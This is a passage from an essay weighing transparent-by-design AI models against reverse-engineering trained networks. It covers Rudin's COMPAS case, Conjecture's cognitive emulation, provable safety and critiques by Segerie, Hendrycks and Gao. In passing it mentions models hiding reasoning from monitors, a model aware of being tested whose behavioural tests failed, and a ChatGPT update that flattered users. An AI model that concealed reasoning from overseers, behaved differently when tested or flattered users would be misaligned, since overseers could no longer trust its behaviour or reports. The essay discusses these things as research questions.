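If the InceptionV1 result holds up under such a test, both sides of the argument over transparent models can use it. Someone who studies trained networks can argue that developers made networks more readable by accident while trying to make them learn better. Readability would then require no loss of performance and no special design, and researchers could wait for developers to fix their architectures and then interpret the resulting networks.

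Someone who wants to design readable networks can point to the same experiment. With the size and data unchanged, the architecture determined whether almost none or almost all of a layer's neurons were readable. The effect was much larger than that of Softmax Linear Units, and it came from changes that developers wanted anyway. This suggests that researchers should look for other changes that need little extra compute, instead of assuming that readability has to take a hundred times as much.

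The wider evidence is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues found that individual units were no easier to interpret in newer vision networks than in InceptionV1. This may disagree with Cammarata partly because their participants judged units from throughout each network, while Cammarata's most striking figure is for one bad layer. In language models, Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in mixture-of-experts layers are less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP layers, but Cammarata sees little difference between the two designs.

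Changes that developers make for performance can also make models harder to interpret. OpenAI's loop in Astra moves some reasoning out of the written text, and testingthewaters expects Goodfire's findings to carry over only until fully recurrent models become normal. Researchers could measure the effect of such changes in advance by training small models with and without each one, then having people rate how interpretable the neurons are without knowing which model they came from. Those experiments would cost far less than training a frontier model, but small models alone may not be a reliable guide, because the results for Softmax Linear Units were weakest in the largest model.

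## Is it a strategic mistake not to build transparent models?

Critics of mechanistic interpretability want different things, though people often quote them together. Some want developers to build transparent models. Others accept ordinary trained networks but want researchers to study them at a higher level than neurons and circuits. Still others would rather put the effort into regulation and testing how models behave. All of them can cite evidence that reverse-engineering has disappointed, but that evidence doesn't show that transparent models would have done better.

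### An explanation that blamed race

The best-known case for transparent models is Rudin's. It concerns high-stakes decisions about people, such as bail and medical treatment, and goes roughly like this:

1. To explain an opaque model, people usually build a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs.
2. The imitation is never perfect. If it were, people could use it instead of the original.
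3. Some explanations are therefore wrong, and nobody knows which. If the simpler model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten.
4. A transparent model is its own explanation, so people should use one wherever it is accurate enough.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether someone will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a simple model that took race into account, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race.

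COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 27% of forms would contain no errors (0.99^130). The three-rule model described earlier needs only age, sex and the number of past crimes, so about 97% of its forms would be correct. On data from one Florida county, the two models were about equally accurate.

Rudin thinks courts still use the opaque product partly because nobody can make much money from a model with three rules. Explanations add to the problem by making an unnecessary black box look acceptable. Rudin suggests a law against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent one performs as well. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are.

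### How much of this applies to language models?

The complaint about imitation applies only partly to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inside of the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. ProPublica's explanation would not be of the second kind if nothing inside COMPAS corresponded to race. In the Dallas experiment, researchers tested an intermediate step by swapping Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. But sparse autoencoders leave out much of what a model does, so an auditor may still not know which explanations to trust.

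Rudin's claim about accuracy applies much less to language models. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, for example, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and the most accurate predictors were simple. Language doesn't come as a table with columns like "number of past crimes", and no transparent language model matches the best opaque ones.

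Rudin's stronger law would therefore not restrict most uses of frontier models. It would fully apply when someone uses a language model for a job a short formula could do, such as ranking loan applicants by income and debt. The weaker law might matter more, because it would require developers to measure how much worse a transparent model performs.

Some researchers reject the choice between building transparent models and studying trained ones. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes three alternatives: designing models so that the faithfulness of an explanation is easy to measure, training models so that their explanations become faithful, and building models that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Today's reasoning models come close to the last alternative, but their written reasoning can leave out information that a monitor needs.

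### Systems built from steps that people can follow

In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal to change the whole system and not just the network. Conjecture objected that developers give AI new abilities by training bigger networks on more data, without learning how the abilities work. As a result, nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do. People were still discovering abilities in GPT-3 long after its release.

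Conjecture proposed combining simpler parts that reason in roughly human ways, and keeping track of every part that nobody understands. It wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Such a system should stay within roughly human abilities and fail in human ways, which existing laws and institutions were designed to handle.

For example, one small language model might list the clauses in a contract, a second might compare them with the law, and a third might write the advice. The models would exchange messages in plain English, so a person could read them.

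Conjecture admitted that this was a slower path to AGI. It also noted that AlphaZero is stronger than Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, and in some sense simpler, although Deep Blue took far more specialized human work. Sutton used a similar example to argue against building in human knowledge. Long chains of steps are also fragile. If a job requires all 20 of its steps to be right, and each is right 95% of the time, the system succeeds only about 36% of the time.

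A commenter on Conjecture's post also objected that the proposal would have almost no effect unless Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Other developers can apply an interpretability tool to their own models, but they can't easily adopt a new way of building AI. Another commenter questioned whether society knows how to keep human-level systems safe, given how AI companies behave.

In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) described a later, more modest version of the proposal. They called it "cognitive software" and meant it to carry out the sort of written instructions people give an intern. They compared ordinary AI development to work on Oracle's database, whose code is reportedly so tangled that programmers run millions of tests after changing one line. They considered neural networks worse because there is no code to inspect.

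By August 2026, Conjecture's website was promoting AI built "by component, using LLMs sparingly", mainly for automating workflows. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's founder, stopped running the company that year and now works for ControlAI, a campaign group. No frontier developer appears to have adopted the approach.

### Code that a computer can prove safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) also ends with something people can inspect, but it begins with an ordinary network:

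1. Developers train a network to do a task, so that it discovers a method.
2. An AI system extracts that method and writes it as ordinary code.
3. A computer searches for a proof that the code obeys a specification, such as never sending money without permission.
4. Developers run the code and discard the network.

Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be very hard, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it. People would still need trained networks and some way to reverse-engineer them, so this proposal is not an argument against mechanistic interpretability.

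Building a transparent model does avoid the problem of faithfulness. The purple neuron described at the start seems to compute "red and blue", which is one line of code. The code and the neuron agree on seven of the eight combinations of colours, but when all three are on, the colours cancel out and the neuron does not activate. The code is wrong as an explanation of the network in that case, but replacing the network with it would be an improvement.

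Tegmark and several colleagues tried the extraction step in 2024 with a program called MIPS. They trained small networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks, and MIPS converted the networks for 32 of those tasks into working Python code. This is a success, but language models are vastly larger and learn much messier tasks. People would also have to specify safe behaviour precisely, which is easier for rules about payments than for an instruction such as "don't manipulate the user".

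Readable code could itself be dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie warns in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that a modular program with GPT-4's abilities would be easy to optimize and perhaps to turn into a system that improves itself.

### Forecasting the weather without following molecules

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should keep studying trained networks but no longer start from their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A neural network is also a complex system, with a huge number of weak connections, so Hendrycks and Hiscott expect to learn more from its overall patterns than from its parts.

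They also argue that no explanation can be both short and complete. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, about a billion times more than a paragraph. If a paragraph captured what the model does, somebody could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same thing. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, and the risks are often in those cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or weakening them. Anthropic did something similar when it subtracted patterns associated with awareness of being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity.

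None of this supports transparent design. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI's power comes from its complexity, and they cite the statistician Leo Breiman's argument that opaque machine learning systems far outperform neat formulas. If they are right, a network restricted to what people can easily follow would miss the same unusual cases that a short explanation leaves out.

A good answer to their argument about length is that people could look things up in an explanation too long to memorize. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Segerie, estimated that a full explanation might be up to 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is still about 200,000 pages.

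Greenblatt's demanding standard is that a model rebuilt from the explanation should perform as well as the original would have if trained with 90% of its compute. By the formula used earlier, with α at 0.05, the rebuilt model's reducible loss could be only about 0.5% higher than the original's. In 2023 Greenblatt thought the field was very far from meeting this standard.

Higher-level methods may not handle unusual cases better. A steering vector, for example, reduces a model's awareness of being tested to a single direction, which leaves out much more than a circuit does. It can still be useful, but someone worried about rare failures would need other checks.

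Whether complete explanations exist is a separate question. Potts, who is more hopeful, points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the field relies on an unproved conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new cases. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the principle is false. The circuit that adds numbers by rotation shows that the principle holds for at least one small network.

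### Is there a more direct way?

Segerie's objection is about priorities. He went through 20 proposed benefits of interpretability and concluded that most could be achieved more directly in other ways. For example, he favoured policy work for getting AI companies to cooperate and behavioural testing for finding dangerous behaviour. He also argued that interpretability had mostly explained things people had already discovered by other means. Researchers noticed grokking, for instance, before they worked out the circuit behind it.

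To Segerie, even detecting deception, which many researchers consider the main purpose of interpretability, seemed infeasible for two reasons. First, a feature isn't dangerous in itself, since a feature for guns may just mean that the model can recognize guns. Second, a model that would seize power if it could may not have a plan to do so for inspectors to find, just as a factory robot has no plan for acting in a jungle.

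Some critics go further and argue that a network could in principle contain behaviour that no inspection would find. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such networks are possible but argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, because training finds only algorithms that can be learned.

Segerie was also unenthusiastic about building transparent systems. He thought cognitive emulation would give far better transparency than interpretability, but he expected it to be an "engineering nightmare" that people would probably never use. He preferred work on regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities, and models that reason in readable English.

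In a later review of the essay, Segerie retracted some of it. He had been surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, and no longer thought that publishing interpretability research was likely to make AI much more capable. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit has since provided a fairly good example, if steering counts as mechanistic interpretability, which Segerie wasn't sure about.

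Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the original essay judged science in the wrong way, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. He also disagreed with Segerie's hope for AI that is safe by design, because he thinks people can design safe networks only by understanding what happens inside them. That is a reason to study trained networks first, but it doesn't settle when researchers should begin designing new ones.

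Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind noted that many of Segerie's objections apply to any attempt to build safe AI. For example, models can also learn to hide things from monitors that read their written reasoning. Shah thought the essay was really an argument for a long pause in AI development.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole network?

Although he defends interpretability, Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to. He gave the example of the ChatGPT update that flattered users. OpenAI analysed the problem informally and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without using a circuit, by changing the training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

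If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make the model misbehave. But he would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually. Anthropic's behavioural tests failed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon after he made this prediction.

He has a better answer to people who cite the bitter lesson. A transformer needs some way to represent the order of its tokens, and early transformers gave each position its own code. Researchers studied what models did with these codes, found their limitations and developed schemes that work for much longer texts. The new schemes don't build in any human knowledge of language, so Sutton's objection doesn't apply. In this case, analyzing trained networks also changed how developers build them.

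Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Programmers who switch to a proper debugger often find they had been making several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on future AI if people know why it works.

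Gao says progress is measurable. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from an explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and check whether the model still performs well. On the strictest tests he can think of, every existing method scores zero. He considers this good news because the field won't run out of room to improve, but it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

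Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model chooses between two names, such as Mary and John, to complete a sentence. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But he acknowledges in a footnote that his team trained new models to be more interpretable, while the 2022 team studied an existing one.

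Gao, one of the leading defenders of complete reverse-engineering, got his best results by changing how the network was trained. He hopes to build an interpretable GPT-1 and learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2, so for him interpreting networks and designing them are parts of the same programme.

One commenter replied that people can't fully understand AI models, because the world is very detailed, the models absorb much of that detail, and no person could keep it all in mind. The commenter still wanted people to work on most of the research Gao described, since it may produce new tools and apply to very different AI systems.

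The two sides also disagree about how to judge results. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that this standard favours methods that beat a simple baseline today, even if they teach people little about the model. Transparent models face the same difficulty, because if people judge them only by current performance, they will nearly always lose to designs that have had years of improvement.

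### Does the choice fulfil itself?

If people expect transparent models to perform badly, few will work on them, so chips, software and training methods will develop around ordinary networks. Transparent models will then be even further behind at the next comparison, and the original expectation will look correct.

Rudin argued years ago that belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability had led many researchers not even to try to build interpretable models. She also wrote that universities were teaching deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that standard software offered little support for those methods. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* still calls the design of interpretable language models "largely unexplored", though it acknowledges that confident claims in the area go further than the evidence supports.

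The charge is plausible for some designs and weak for others, depending on how large a penalty research would have to remove. Patel and Han's figure for six years of better recipes, a factor of 3.7 in compute, gives a rough sense of scale, since it works out at about 1.24 a year. If researchers reduced a transparent design's penalty at that rate, or at a more hopeful factor of two a year, closing the gap would take this long:

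| Starting penalty | Improving 1.24× a year | Improving 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 years | 1 year |
| 10× | 11 years | 3 years |
| 100× | 21 years | 7 years |
| 1,000× | 32 years | 10 years |

These gains would have to be in addition to any improvements that also help ordinary models. A new design probably has more easy improvements left than an old one, but far fewer people are working on it. So neglect could easily explain why nobody uses a design with a twofold penalty, such as the early version of Softmax Linear Units. It explains the disuse of weight-sparse models much less convincingly, because their penalty is far larger and comes partly from how chips work.

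Developers adopt new architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models and Astra's loop, when these save computation. Transparent designs rarely do, so more research alone may not persuade developers to use them. A law like the one Rudin proposed would give developers a reason to use them, as would customers who insisted on models they could check.

### Who works on what?

The choice can be self-fulfilling only if researchers put much more effort into studying trained networks than into designing transparent ones. They probably do, but nobody seems to have published separate staffing or funding figures for the two.

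The figures people do quote compare interpretability with other safety work, and they describe students in 2023, not laboratories in 2026. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were about interpretability in June 2023. At hackathons run by Apart Research, interpretability events attracted 3.12 times as many participants as other technical ones. Even Ngo, who disagreed with most of the essay, thought these numbers meant that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

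Judging by indirect signs, the field seems to heavily favour studying trained networks, though some of its best-known groups are already working on transparent ones too. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly study trained models. OpenAI's team has trained weight-sparse models, and Guide Labs builds transparent models as a business. Goodfire does a great deal of post-hoc work but also wants to influence training through intentional design.

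There is a good case for funding both the study of trained networks and the design of transparent ones, because nobody knows whether dangerous models will arrive before a transparent design could be widely adopted. Several commenters on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* wanted this kind of variety, and one was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had taken different approaches.

The two kinds of work still compete for researchers. Someone who spends three years on a new architecture isn't checking the models that more than a billion people already use, and developers may never adopt the result. Funders can limit this risk by starting with small controlled comparisons, like the one in which Guide Labs trained models with and without its concept module. Such comparisons cost little and can give an early idea of whether a design's penalty is closer to twofold or a hundredfold.
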